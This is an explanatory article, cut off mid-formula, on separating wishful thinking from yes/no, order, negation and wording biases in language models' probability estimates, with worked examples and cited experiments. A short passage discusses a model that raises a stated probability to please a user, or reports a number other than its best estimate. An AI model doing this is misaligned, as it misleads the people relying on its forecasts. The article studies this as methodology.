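# Telling desirability bias apart from yes-bias, negation errors and wording effects in language models' probability estimates

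## What a desirability effect is and what can imitate it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate how likely an event is, for example that a product launch has a 70% chance of succeeding or that a patient has a 20% chance of relapsing. People use these estimates in planning and risk assessment, so it matters whether the estimates are biased towards good outcomes. Psychologists have long studied the same bias in people, calling it wishful thinking.

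A *desirability effect*, or desirability bias, occurs when someone's wanting or not wanting an outcome changes the probability given to it, while the evidence stays the same. Because this definition is causal, to show the effect an experimenter has to keep the evidence fixed, change the preference and find that the probability changes too.

In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) gave four models scenarios that stated the probability of an outcome, for instance as the 50% average of 100 simulation trials. They varied how much the model's character stood to gain or lose. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 played a character with a stake in a football match, its average estimate was 66.5% for a highly desirable outcome, 40.0% for a highly undesirable one, and 50% in the neutral baseline. Most other combinations of model and scenario showed no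 such pattern, and no model showed it for draws of balls from an urn.

### Neighbouring ideas

A forecast can be too high for reasons other than desire. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) excluded from their review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, every study that showed only that people were overoptimistic. A roulette player may expect to win because of a mistaken theory about runs of luck. Someone may underestimate the risk of a disease because they don't know what causes it. A language model could likewise overestimate a student's chances of passing because its training text has more stories about students who pass than students who fail.

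A correlation between hopes and forecasts is also not enough to show a desirability effect. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that Roosevelt would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that what voters know about a candidate may shape both whom they like and whom they expect to win, and that some voters may come to prefer the candidate they expect to win.

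The idea of a desirability effect also does not apply cleanly when the person who wants an outcome can influence it. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so the wish is evidence that she will win. A model that raises its estimate on learning of the wish may be reasoning well. In a clean test, the person with the preference cannot affect the outcome.

*Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It differs from a desirability effect, which depends on how desirable the predicted outcome is. A model does not look better, for example, for predicting that a stranger will pass an exam. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had four models fill in four health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire,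 the answers described a healthier person when all the items appeared together, which made the questionnaire recognisable, than when each item appeared alone. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, told nine models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression, and found consistently large shifts in their personality scores on ordinary rating scales.

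If a user hopes for a pass and the model gives a higher probability to please them, the definition counts this as a desirability effect, because a preference changed the number. Whether the model's underlying estimate also changed is a separate question that matters for judging the model's honesty.

### Three artifacts in one exam question

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) includes a scenario about a university student preparing for a final exam. The student went to most of the classes and has gone over the material, but is shakier on some topics than others. GPT-5.4 put the chance that the student passes at 72 out of 100 and, in a separate query, the chance that the student does not pass at 20.

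Suppose a researcher had seen only the 72 and thought it rather high. Ignorance or a sound reading of the evidence could explain it, but so could any of three artifacts (patterns caused by how the question is asked).

**Acquiescence**, or yes-bias, is a tendency to agree with a statement no matter what it says (Krosnick's definition, cited in Braun's 2025 paper *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*). In probability estimates, it means giving a higher number to whatever the question states. For example, "Is the weather good?" can draw a different response from "Is the weather good or bad?" The opposite, a no-bias, is also possible, and Braun mostly found this in English. A yes-bias looks like optimism when the question names the good outcome. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) noted that the way people use a probability scale can also raise their estimates for any event, wanted or unwanted.

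**A model's probabilities for an event and its complement may not sum to one.** The *complement* of an event is the event that occurs exactly when the first does not, so "the student does not pass" is the complement of "the student passes". *Question polarity* is the choice between asking about an event and asking about its complement. The *sum excess* is the sum of the two probabilities minus one, which is zero for a coherent forecaster. GPT-5.4's two answers have a sum excess of 0.72 + 0.20 − 1 = −0.08. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) illustrates a positive excess with a system that gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim has support and 0.6 that it lacks support, an excess of 0.30.

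A yes-bias is one cause of such an excess, and mishandled negation is another. A model that gives "passes" a probability of 0.70 but overlooks the word "not" will also give 0.70 to "does not pass", when it should give 0.30. A researcher who asked only the negative question would mistakenly conclude that the model's estimates are biased toward pessimism.

People usually avoid this error when they answer in numbers. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, suggests that people given a percentage scale remember to divide 100 points between the two possibilities. In one experiment, students judged two rivals for a political award. On a scale of verbal phrases, with each rating scored from 0 to 10, the two ratings summed to 10.3 when the evidence favoured neither rival and 12.4 when it favoured both. The summed numerical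 ratings rose only from 9.9 to 10.5. A model asked each question in a fresh conversation has no earlier answer to balance against. People's probabilities for a full set of outcomes can also sum to less than one, under conditions that Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*.

**Valence framing** means describing the same state of affairs in favourable or unfavourable words. "The student passes" and "the student avoids failing" usually report the same result, but the second contains an unpleasant word. If a model gives higher numbers to pleasantly worded statements, it will seem to favour good outcomes, because good outcomes are usually described in pleasant words. The comparison works only if the two statements are exactly equivalent, and these may not be, since a student who misses the exam through illness does not pass but may not count as having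 failed.

### The response model

One equation can hold all these influences. For an *item*, meaning one scenario or event about which the experimenter asks several versions of a question, write the reported probability *r* of the outcome in the question as

*r* = *p* + *a* + *s* × *d* + *w*

- *p* is the belief: the probability that the model would give to that outcome if nothing distorted the answer.
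- *a* is the answering pull: the amount by which the report for any event rises or falls because the question is about that event. A yes-bias makes it positive and a no-bias negative.
- *d* is the desirability shift: the amount that a preference adds to a wanted outcome and takes from an unwanted one. The sign *s* is +1 for a wanted outcome, −1 for an unwanted one and 0 where nobody cares.
- *w* collects the wording shifts, from pleasant or unpleasant words and from negation.

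With *p* = 0.50, *a* = 0.03, *d* = 0.04 and *w* = 0.01, the reported probability of a wanted pass is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.58. The reported probability of the unwanted failure is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.49, assuming its wording causes no shift.

A model with no preference can look optimistic or pessimistic depending on which question the experimenter asks. Suppose its belief is 0.50, its answering pull is 0.08, and the other terms are zero. It answers 0.58 when asked "What is the probability that the student passes?", which looks optimistic. It also answers 0.58 when asked "What is the probability that the student does not pass?", which looks pessimistic.

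Other models would give the same 0.58 for passing:

| What lies behind the 0.58 | "passes" | "does not pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of 0.58, no distortion | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Belief of 0.50, answering pull of 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Belief of 0.50, desirability shift of 0.08 towards passing | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Belief of 0.50, wording shift of 0.08 for "passes" only | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Asking both questions reveals the answering pull but does not separate the undistorted model from the wishful one, since both give 0.58 to passing and 0.42 to not passing. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to reverse the preference, so that someone now hopes the student will not pass. The undistorted model still gives 0.58 to passing, while the wishful one drops to 0.42. A *crossed design* includes this reversal because it runs every combination of preference, polarity and wording.

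The equation is a simplification. It assumes that the influences add up and do not alter one another, which cannot hold near the ends of the scale, where a belief of 0.97 and a pull of 0.08 would give 1.05. It also assumes that the pull is the same for every event and that the beliefs are coherent, so that a belief of 0.70 in passing goes with 0.30 in not passing. Negation errors do not fit the equation well either, because the wording shift they cause depends on the belief. The model that overlooks "not" has a wording shift of 0.40 when its belief in passing is 0.70, and of zero when that belief is 0.50.

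The desirability term also assumes that estimates for wanted and unwanted outcomes move by equal amounts in opposite directions, which may not be true of people. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) describe Vosgerau's hypothesis that people mistake their excitement about a stake for a sign that the event is likely. That would raise estimates for both wanted and unwanted outcomes relative to neutral ones, and in the equation it would look more like an answering pull that grows with the stakes.

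### Why the cause matters

Suppose a school offers tutoring to every student whose chance of not passing is at least 0.55, and it uses the model with the answering pull of 0.08 to estimate that chance. If the school asks for a student's chance of not passing, the estimate is 0.58 and the student is offered tutoring. If it asks for the same student's chance of passing, the estimate is again 0.58, so the school infers a 0.42 chance of not passing and doesn't offer tutoring.

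The school can easily correct for yes-bias by asking both questions, converting the second answer into a probability of passing (1 − 0.58 = 0.42) and averaging it with the first, which recovers the model's belief of 0.50. Averaging doesn't correct the wishful model, because its answers of 0.58 and 0.42 both imply a 0.58 chance of passing. That model needs different training, or a prompt that leaves out who hopes for which outcome. For a model that misinterprets "not", the first thing to try is a plainer question.

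A general warning against optimism is a less precise tool. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. A lower average could mean that a preference had weakened, or equally that the model had begun to give lower numbers to everything.

The causes also have different implications for honesty. *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* (Park, Windschitl and colleagues) distinguishes a subjective probability, which is an internal belief, from the judgment a person communicates. A preference could act on either. If it distorts the belief, the language model reports sincerely but is wrong. If it shifts only the report, the language model is telling people something other than its best estimate, which is a failure of honesty. The response model cannot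 separate these cases, because *d* measures only the shift in the reported number. An answering pull also separates the report from the belief, but it serves nobody's wishes and resembles a measurement error more than dishonesty.

### How to get a probability out of a model

The simplest way to get a probability estimate from a model is to ask for a number. Cho and Koshiyama request a whole number from 0 to 100 with a sentence or two of reasoning. This works with any chatbot, but the numbers are coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that when models state their confidence in an answer, the figure is usually between 80% and 100% and usually a multiple of 5. If a model also rounds its forecasts to multiples of 5, a true shift of two points may leave most answers unchanged and move a few by five points.

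A second way to get a probability is to take it directly from the model's calculations. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), so after a yes/no question the experimenter can look up the probability of "yes". Because other tokens also get some probability, the experimenter usually divides by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.45 and "no" has 0.30, the result is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. Companies often restrict access to these probabilities, and according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), most providers reveal only the few most probable tokens.

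Token probabilities also depend heavily on the surrounding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token probability of fixed answers to factual questions in five open models. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

The third way is to ask the same yes/no question many times and take the share of "yes" replies as the estimate. If 58 of 100 replies are "yes", the estimate is 0.58, with a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 0.05. An answering pull of 0.08 would be hard to tell from noise. With 1,000 replies, the standard error falls to about 0.016. But a model with a belief of 0.60 may say "yes" every time, since "yes" is the better guess, and more replies won't fix that. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* found that answers bunched in this way when models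 repeatedly named a single travel destination, while the distributions they stated in numbers were much more spread out.

In people, the size of a desirability effect depends on whether they are asked for a yes or no or for a number. In the 30 experiments summarised by Krizan and Windschitl (2009), desire had a large effect on people's predictions for games of chance and essentially none on the probabilities they gave. Park and colleagues later found stronger bias in predictions than in likelihood judgments for a basketball game and an endurance race as well. Models may not show the same difference, but a count of yes/no replies measures predictions and a stated number measures a likelihood judgment, so a desirability effect could appear in one and be missing from the other.

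The artifacts also vary with the method used to read the model's answers. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the same statements and their negations and read the answers in two ways. The average sum excess was −0.264 with token probabilities and +0.054 with stated numbers. An experimenter who switched methods halfway through a study could mistake that difference for an effect of the preference.

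## Measuring a model's pull towards yes or no

Survey researchers have studied acquiescence in people for decades. One possible cause is that respondents dislike contradicting whoever wrote the questionnaire. Braun cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%.

The usual safeguard against yes-bias is a *reverse-keyed item*, a statement that points the opposite way from others in the same questionnaire. A personality test might contain both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". If 60% of respondents agree with the first and 50% with the second, at least 10% have agreed with both. Averaging the 60% who agreed with the first and the 50% who disagreed with the second cancels the bias and gives an estimate that (60 + 50) / 2 = 55% of respondents are talkative.

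Such pairs are imperfect, because someone who is neither talkative nor quiet can honestly reject both statements. An event and its complement don't have this problem, since one of them must happen.

Experiments so far have found that language models are pulled towards yes in some cases and towards no in others, depending on the model, the wording and the comparison the experimenter makes. This differs from the human yes-bias, which models might be expected to copy because they learn from human writing.

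### Comparing yes/no questions with neutral ones

Braun took two-option questions about legal texts from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Five models answered each question in five phrasings. The neutral phrasing offered both options, for instance "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. The other four asked for a yes or no:

- "Is this clause valid?"
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
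- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, switching from the neutral phrasing to the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. These relative figures can mislead when the starting number is small. Gemma 2's share of "no" answers rose by 144%, from 12% to 29%, while GPT-4o's rose by 70%, from 37% to 63%, which is a larger increase in percentage points. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. In German, the same switch raised the number of "no" answers by 220% for Mistral Small and lowered it by 24% for GPT-4o.

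Braun also reports that, in English, four of the five models gave the answer "no" more often when asked "Do you disagree?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. Braun concludes from this that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means.

The counts support that conclusion less strongly than the percentages seem to. The percentages compare "no" with the neutral choice of the second option ("void"), although answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means choosing the first option ("valid"). Compared with the neutral choice of the first option, "no" became less common for all five models. For example, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral phrasing, but answered "no" to the "disagree" question 1,476 times.

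Braun's counts also allow a check without the neutral question. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are opposite questions, so a consistent model's shares of "yes" to the two should sum to 100%. The last column gives the sum excess (how far the sum is above 100%), calculated from the English counts.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum excess |
|---|---|---|---|
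| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 59.0% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41.7% | 78.4% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.3% | 52.7% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 92.1% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 56.5% | −0.02 |

On this measure, four of the five models have a yes-bias and GPT-4o has almost no bias. Misreading "disagree" as "agree" could explain the excess for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2, which mostly answer "yes" to "Do you agree?". It could not explain the excess for Llama 3.3 70B, because that model would then have answered "yes" to each question only 38% of the time.

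The same answers therefore suggest a no-bias when the baseline is the neutral question and a yes-bias when it is the opposite question. One possible reason is that the neutral question also biases answers. Braun always listed the option corresponding to "yes" first, so a model that favours the first option in a list would seem to move towards "no" when the list was removed. Experimenters who want to measure a model's pull towards yes or no should reverse the question rather than rely on a neutral version.

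### Saying no in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, reversed the question and compared the models with people. Most of the models leaned towards "no", while people did not.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of the method. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call instead of helping. Answering "no" to both gives contradictory advice.

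Both versions of the question are necessary because people and models also show *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing. If a model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the meeting, the answer may reflect omission bias or a bias towards the word "no". Asking whether to stay separates the two, because omission bias then leads to "yes" and a bias towards "no" still leads to "no". Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the models.

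A study of everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts had 491 participants. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions. The gap for the four models was between 9.8 and 33.7 points. These models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) are now several generations old.

Cheung and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the bias came from. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the version trained for use as a chatbot had a strong no-bias. The version with only the initial training on text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training introduced the bias. A measurement on one version of a model may therefore not hold for another built from the same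 base.

The comparison doesn't show why a model favours "no". When a prompt ends "answer yes or no", the model could be favouring the word itself, the last option listed or a negative verdict. Labels can also matter by themselves. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

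### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) designed an experiment to separate these three sources. It uses twenty moral dilemmas, nineteen of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The revised version covers ten models in 23 configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting). The models received 1,353,104 prompts, each in a fresh conversation. The main analysis leaves out two veterinary dilemmas that several Claude models refused to answer.

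Huang reverses a question's polarity by changing only the verb, asking both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same action. A model with a consistent view says "yes" to exactly one of them, so its two shares of "yes" sum to one. Huang calls the sum minus one the *apparent* bias. This is the sum excess for yes/no answers, and it runs from −1 for a model that always says "no" to +1 for a model that always says "yes". In the response model, the answering pull *a* is half the excess, because the pull raises or lowers both shares of "yes".

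Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had an apparent bias of −0.91. Averaged over the two questions, it answered "yes" about 5% of the time, compared with 50% for a consistent model.

**Reversing the printed order**, from "answer yes or no" to "answer no or yes", separates the pull of a word from the pull of its position. A negative excess stays negative if the model favours the word "no", but changes sign if the model favours the last position, because "yes" now comes last. The average of the two excesses therefore gives the pull of the word, and half their difference gives the pull of the position.

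Huang's figures for Sonnet 4.5 imply an excess of −0.91 in the usual order and −0.48 in the reversed order:

- word: (−0.91 − 0.48) / 2 ≈ −0.70
- position: (−0.91 + 0.48) / 2 ≈ −0.21

The two parts add up to the original −0.91. About three quarters of the apparent bias comes from the word and the rest from a preference for the option printed last. People filling in written surveys, by contrast, tend to favour the options printed first.

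The steps so far cannot separate the word "no" from the negative verdict, because "no" always expresses that verdict. Huang therefore replaces the words with neutral labels, asking for "A" for yes or "B" for no, and then swaps the letters. With the two verbs and two printed orders, this makes eight prompts for each dilemma. Every letter, position and verdict occurs equally often with every other, so averaging over the eight prompts isolates the effect of each.

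*Verdict attachment* is the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative answers across the eight prompts. A consistent model gives as many affirmative answers as negative ones, so its verdict attachment is zero. Huang calculates the pull of the letter "A" and of the first position in the same way.

| Pull | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias with "yes or no" | −0.91 | −0.08 |
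| – from the word (and verdict) | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| – from the position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Affirmative verdict, with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Letter "A" | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| First position, with letters | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Both configurations had reasoning switched off. Sonnet 4.5 has a strong pull towards the word "no" but hardly any towards a negative verdict. When letters replaced the words, it chose "B" in about 70% of its answers, so the experimenter has to run both assignments of letters to yes and no.

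OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased on ordinary yes/no questions, but when it answered with letters instead of "yes" or "no", it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. An ordinary yes/no question measures only the combined effect of a model's bias towards a word and its bias towards a verdict, so a result near zero could mean that the two biases offset each other.

Neutrality explains little of Sonnet 4.5's result, although a neutral model could also answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", like the person who is neither talkative nor quiet. Such a model would also choose the letter for "no" both times, giving a strongly negative verdict attachment, whereas Sonnet's was +0.04. The +0.04 comes from only 11 dilemmas, because many replies were unusable. With the numerals 1 and 2 as labels, all 18 dilemmas had usable answers and the verdict attachment was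 −0.13. In a separate test, Huang let most of the configurations answer in their own words, and they committed to a course of action in 97.5% of their replies.

### What changed between the versions

The title of Huang's first version, from July 2026, attributes the yes-no bias to answer order and wording, "not shifts in moral judgment". In that version, only Claude models showed a large apparent bias, and verdict attachment was close to zero in every leading model. The title is too simple for the newer models added in the revision. Besides Luna's +0.42, verdict attachment with letters was +0.26 for Claude Sonnet 5 and +0.22 for GPT-5.4 mini, again with reasoning off.

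The revision also tested whether the results depend on how the experimenter reverses the question. Huang rewrote the whole question so that one version asked about one course of action and the other about the alternative, instead of exchanging "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. Luna's apparent bias on ordinary yes/no questions went from −0.08 to −0.35, while Sonnet 4.5's hardly changed, from −0.91 to −0.96.

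Luna's clean result on yes/no questions and its strong pull towards the affirmative verdict are therefore both specific to one way of reversing the question. An experimenter who tries only one reversal could classify the model as unbiased or as inclined to say "no", depending on the reversal chosen.

Reasoning changes the results too. Turning reasoning on moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 as the reasoning setting rose from none to low to high, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. The setting does not reliably indicate how much a model reasons. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

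### From yes/no answers to stated probabilities

A model's pull towards the word "no" does not necessarily carry over to its numerical forecasts, because a request for a number from 0 to 100 does not present "yes" and "no" as options in a particular order. The model could still be pulled towards the event named in the question, since the question names that event rather than its complement.

In Huang's experiment, the models also rated how morally acceptable each action and its alternative were, on scales such as 0 to 10. Huang varied the wording, the scale and its direction, and combined the ratings into a score from −1 to +1. Across equivalent forms of the question, the score typically had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21, while the bias in yes/no answers, an average shift in one direction, reached 0.9. These are different measures, so their ratio has no exact meaning, but the ratings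 were clearly more stable than the yes/no answers.

They varied too much to ignore. A variation of 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1 corresponds to 5 to 10 percentage points, because that scale is twice as wide as the probability scale. Without careful balancing, a desirability shift of four points, as in the earlier exam example, would be hard to detect against this variation.

Most of the variation in the ratings came from the wording (whether the question used "acceptable", "right" or "should"), the direction of the scale, and combinations of the two. Switching between a 10-point and a 100-point scale accounted for only 2–3% of the variation. If forecasts behave similarly, an experimenter will learn more from changing the wording and reversing the scale than from making the scale finer.

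Moral ratings are not probabilities, however, and an action and its alternative can both be fairly acceptable. The earlier results for Qwen3.8-27B are closer to forecasting. Its sum excess was negative with token probabilities and positive with stated numbers, so a pull measured with yes/no answers may have the wrong sign for a numerical forecast. The experimenter has to measure the pull again in the format the study will use.

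The pull also depends on how certain the model is. In Huang's data, it was largest when the model was undecided about a dilemma and disappeared when the model had a firm view. Gemini 3 Flash seemed unbiased partly because it was undecided on only three of the dilemmas. A forecasting test of near-certain events could therefore miss a pull that matters for estimates near 50%.

### A forecasting crowd above 50%

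Schoenegger and colleagues' *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found an early sign of a possible yes-bias in forecasts from twelve models on 31 yes/no questions. The mean forecast was above 50%, although the questions resolved "yes" and "no" almost equally often. The paper describes this as an acquiescence effect.

The result could also come from optimism, from mistaken beliefs or from luck. Suppose, for illustration, that the mean forecast was 0.57 and that a well-informed forecaster would have averaged 0.48. If the authors had also asked about the complement of every event, the possible causes would have predicted different means:

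| Cause of the gap of 0.09 | Mean for the events | Mean for the complements |
|---|---|---|
| Answering pull of 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Desirability shift of 0.09, every "yes" outcome wanted | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Beliefs too high by 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

If each question is asked in only one polarity, only the first column of numbers is available, and it is the same in every row. The second column would identify a pull towards yes or no but, as in the exam example, would not separate optimism from mistaken beliefs.

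Optimism is a less plausible explanation if the questions mix good and bad news. Suppose that "yes" is the wanted outcome for 18 questions and the unwanted one for 9, and that nobody cares about the other 4. A desirability shift of 0.09 would then raise the mean by only 0.09 × (18 − 9) / 31, or about 0.03. To raise the mean by 0.09, the shift would have to be 0.31, which is implausibly large.

Sorting the questions this way lets us check existing data for desirability bias, since only that bias shifts the estimates for the two groups in opposite directions. The check is rough because the model's estimates may be more accurate for one group than for the other.

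Luck is a serious problem with only 31 questions. If each event had a true chance of about 50% and the events were independent, the share resolving "yes" would have a standard error of √(0.25 / 31), or about 0.09. An unbiased forecaster's average forecast could easily differ from that share by 0.09. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take 400 questions. Asking about both an event and its complement avoids this problem, because the two forecasts should sum to one whatever the outcome.

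### Running the test

Which prompts to run depends on whether the main study asks for yes/no answers or numerical forecasts. For yes/no answers, the minimum is four prompts per item, which combine both polarities of the question with both printed orders of the answers. Eight more prompts, with neutral labels in place of "yes" and "no", separate a preference for the word from a preference for the verdict. For numerical forecasts, the minimum is also four prompts, which ask about the event and its complement on a scale where 100 means certain and again on a scale where 100 means impossible. The experimenter can then convert every answer to the first scale and calculate the excess for each original scale.

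In both formats, at least some items should have a second wording of the complement. For example, "Will the launch not succeed?" and "Will the launch fall short of its target?" would both work if the scenario defines success as reaching the target. Luna's results show how much one reversal can differ from another.

The items should resemble those in the main study and include many on which the model is undecided, such as those with pilot forecasts between 30% and 70%. More items give a more precise estimate. With 18 dilemmas, the 95% interval for Luna's verdict attachment extended about 0.15 on either side of the estimate. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so narrowing it to ±0.05 would require nine times as many, or 162.

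Repeating the same prompt helps less than varying its form. In Huang's moral ratings, differences between repetitions made up about 10% of the variation in the median configuration, and differences between forms made up the rest. Three repetitions of twelve prompts for 162 items come to 5,832 calls. If the probability estimate comes only from yes/no replies, the experimenter will need more than three repetitions, because with three the share of yes replies can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

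Suppose a model produces these shares of "yes" for a product launch:

| Printed order | "Will the launch succeed?" | "Will the launch not succeed?" | Sum excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| "no or yes" | 0.74 | 0.28 | +0.02 |

The word part is (−0.10 + 0.02) / 2 = −0.04, and the position part is (−0.10 − 0.02) / 2 = −0.06. The model leans slightly towards "no" and a little more strongly towards whichever answer comes last. Converting the two answers about the complement (1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and 1 − 0.28 = 0.72) and averaging all four cancels the additive pulls and gives a probability of 0.74 for success.

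In a real test, the experimenter averages these parts over all the items and calculates an interval. The results then have the following readings:

- **The excess is clearly positive or negative in both orders.** The model has a yes-bias or a no-bias in this format, so the main study needs both polarities.
- **The excess changes sign when the order changes.** The position of the answer is the main cause. Balancing the order, or asking for a number, removes it.
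- **The word part is large but verdict attachment is near zero.** The model responds to the words "yes" and "no". Numerical forecasts may be free of this pull.
- **Verdict attachment is large.** The model tends to affirm or reject what the question states, and changing the answer words will not remove the tendency.
- **Everything is near zero.** The width of the interval decides what follows. An average excess of 0.00 with an interval from −0.10 to +0.10 still allows an answering pull of 0.05 in either direction.

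Researchers studying desirability often don't need to find the exact source of the pull, because an additive pull cancels when every item appears in both polarities. The source matters when they choose an answer format or compare studies that used different formats.

Correcting for the pull works better for averages than for single answers. Huang used Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the original dilemmas to predict its behaviour on ten new ones. The predicted average for the word part was −0.44 and the actual average was −0.49, but the predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20).

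The experimenter should also count the replies that the software could not parse, separately for each form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting often put its "yes" or "no" in bold or italics with a full stop, and Huang's strict parser rejected those replies. The share of parsed replies ranged from 44% to 78% across the combinations of verb and order, so dropping the unparsed replies could have created a false difference between forms.

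Finally, the test should run at about the same time as the main study. When Huang sent identical prompts to Luna again after 3 to 14 days, 14% of the answers changed. The average stance barely moved, so most of these changes were probably random, but only a repeated test can distinguish random variation from a change in the model.

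## Checking whether an event and its complement sum to one

An experimenter who asks about both an event and its complement can check whether the answers sum to one, without waiting for the outcome. This check is good at detecting a yes-bias but poor at detecting a desirability effect, as follows from the response model.

### What the sum and the difference measure

Take a wanted event E, with belief *p*, answering pull *a* and desirability shift *d*. Its complement, not-E, is unwanted and has a belief of 1 − *p*. Without wording shifts, the two reported probabilities are

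*r*(E) = *p* + *a* + *d*

*r*(not-E) = 1 − *p* + *a* − *d*

Adding them cancels the belief and the desirability shift, and subtracting them cancels the answering pull:

*r*(E) + *r*(not-E) − 1 = 2*a*

*r*(E) − *r*(not-E) = 2*p* − 1 + 2*d*

The sum therefore exceeds one by twice the answering pull. Adding one to the difference between the two answers and halving the result gives *p* + *d*, but no arithmetic on the two answers can separate the belief *p* from the desire *d*.

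On the exam question from Cho and Koshiyama, GPT-5.4 gave a probability of 0.72 for the event and 0.20 for its complement. The sum excess is −0.08, which implies an answering pull of −0.04. The difference between the answers is 0.52, which implies that *p* + *d* is (0.52 + 1) / 2 = 0.76. That could be a belief of 0.76 with no wishful shift, or a belief of 0.66 with a wishful shift of 0.10.

A model with a belief of 0.60 and a desirability shift of 0.10 answers 0.70 for the event and 0.30 for its complement. These answers sum to one, so the model passes the check, as does the wishful model in the earlier exam example.

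Wording shifts slightly complicate the result. If the first question's wording adds *w*₁ and the second's adds *w*₂, the sum exceeds one by 2*a* + *w*₁ + *w*₂. An excess of 0.04 could come from a pull of 0.02 or from a wording shift of 0.04 that affects only the word "passes".

### When a preference does enter the sum

The desirability shift cancels only if a preference raises the estimate for the wanted outcome by as much as it lowers the estimate for the unwanted one. If it instead adds *u* to the first estimate and subtracts *v* from the second, the sum exceeds one by 2*a* + *u* − *v*.

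With a belief of 0.60, no answering pull, *u* = 0.10 and *v* = 0.04, the model answers 0.70 for the event and 0.36 for its complement. These sum to 1.06. An answering pull of 0.03 on each answer would produce the same excess of 0.06, but here the preference caused all of it.

A neutral version of the same item, in which nobody cares about the result, reveals the mistake. The answers there are 0.60 and 0.40, with no excess, whereas a response bias unrelated to preference would produce an excess in the neutral version too. Reversing the preference doesn't reveal the mistake, because when the event becomes the unwanted outcome, the answers are 0.56 and 0.50 and the excess is again 0.06.

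The neutral version also tests Vosgerau's idea that excitement about a stake makes any outcome seem more likely. If the estimates for the two outcomes summed to 1 without a stake, and the stake raised each by 0.05, they would sum to 1.10 with it.

### Signed and unsigned measures

Researchers who study forecasting often want to know how badly a model contradicts itself and don't mind in which direction. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure this with money. Their paper appeared in December 2024 and then at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. It treats the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculates the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If the model gives *q* to the event and *q*′ to its complement, the guaranteed profit is

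*V* = −2 ln( √(*q*(1 − *q*′)) + √((1 − *q*)*q*′) )

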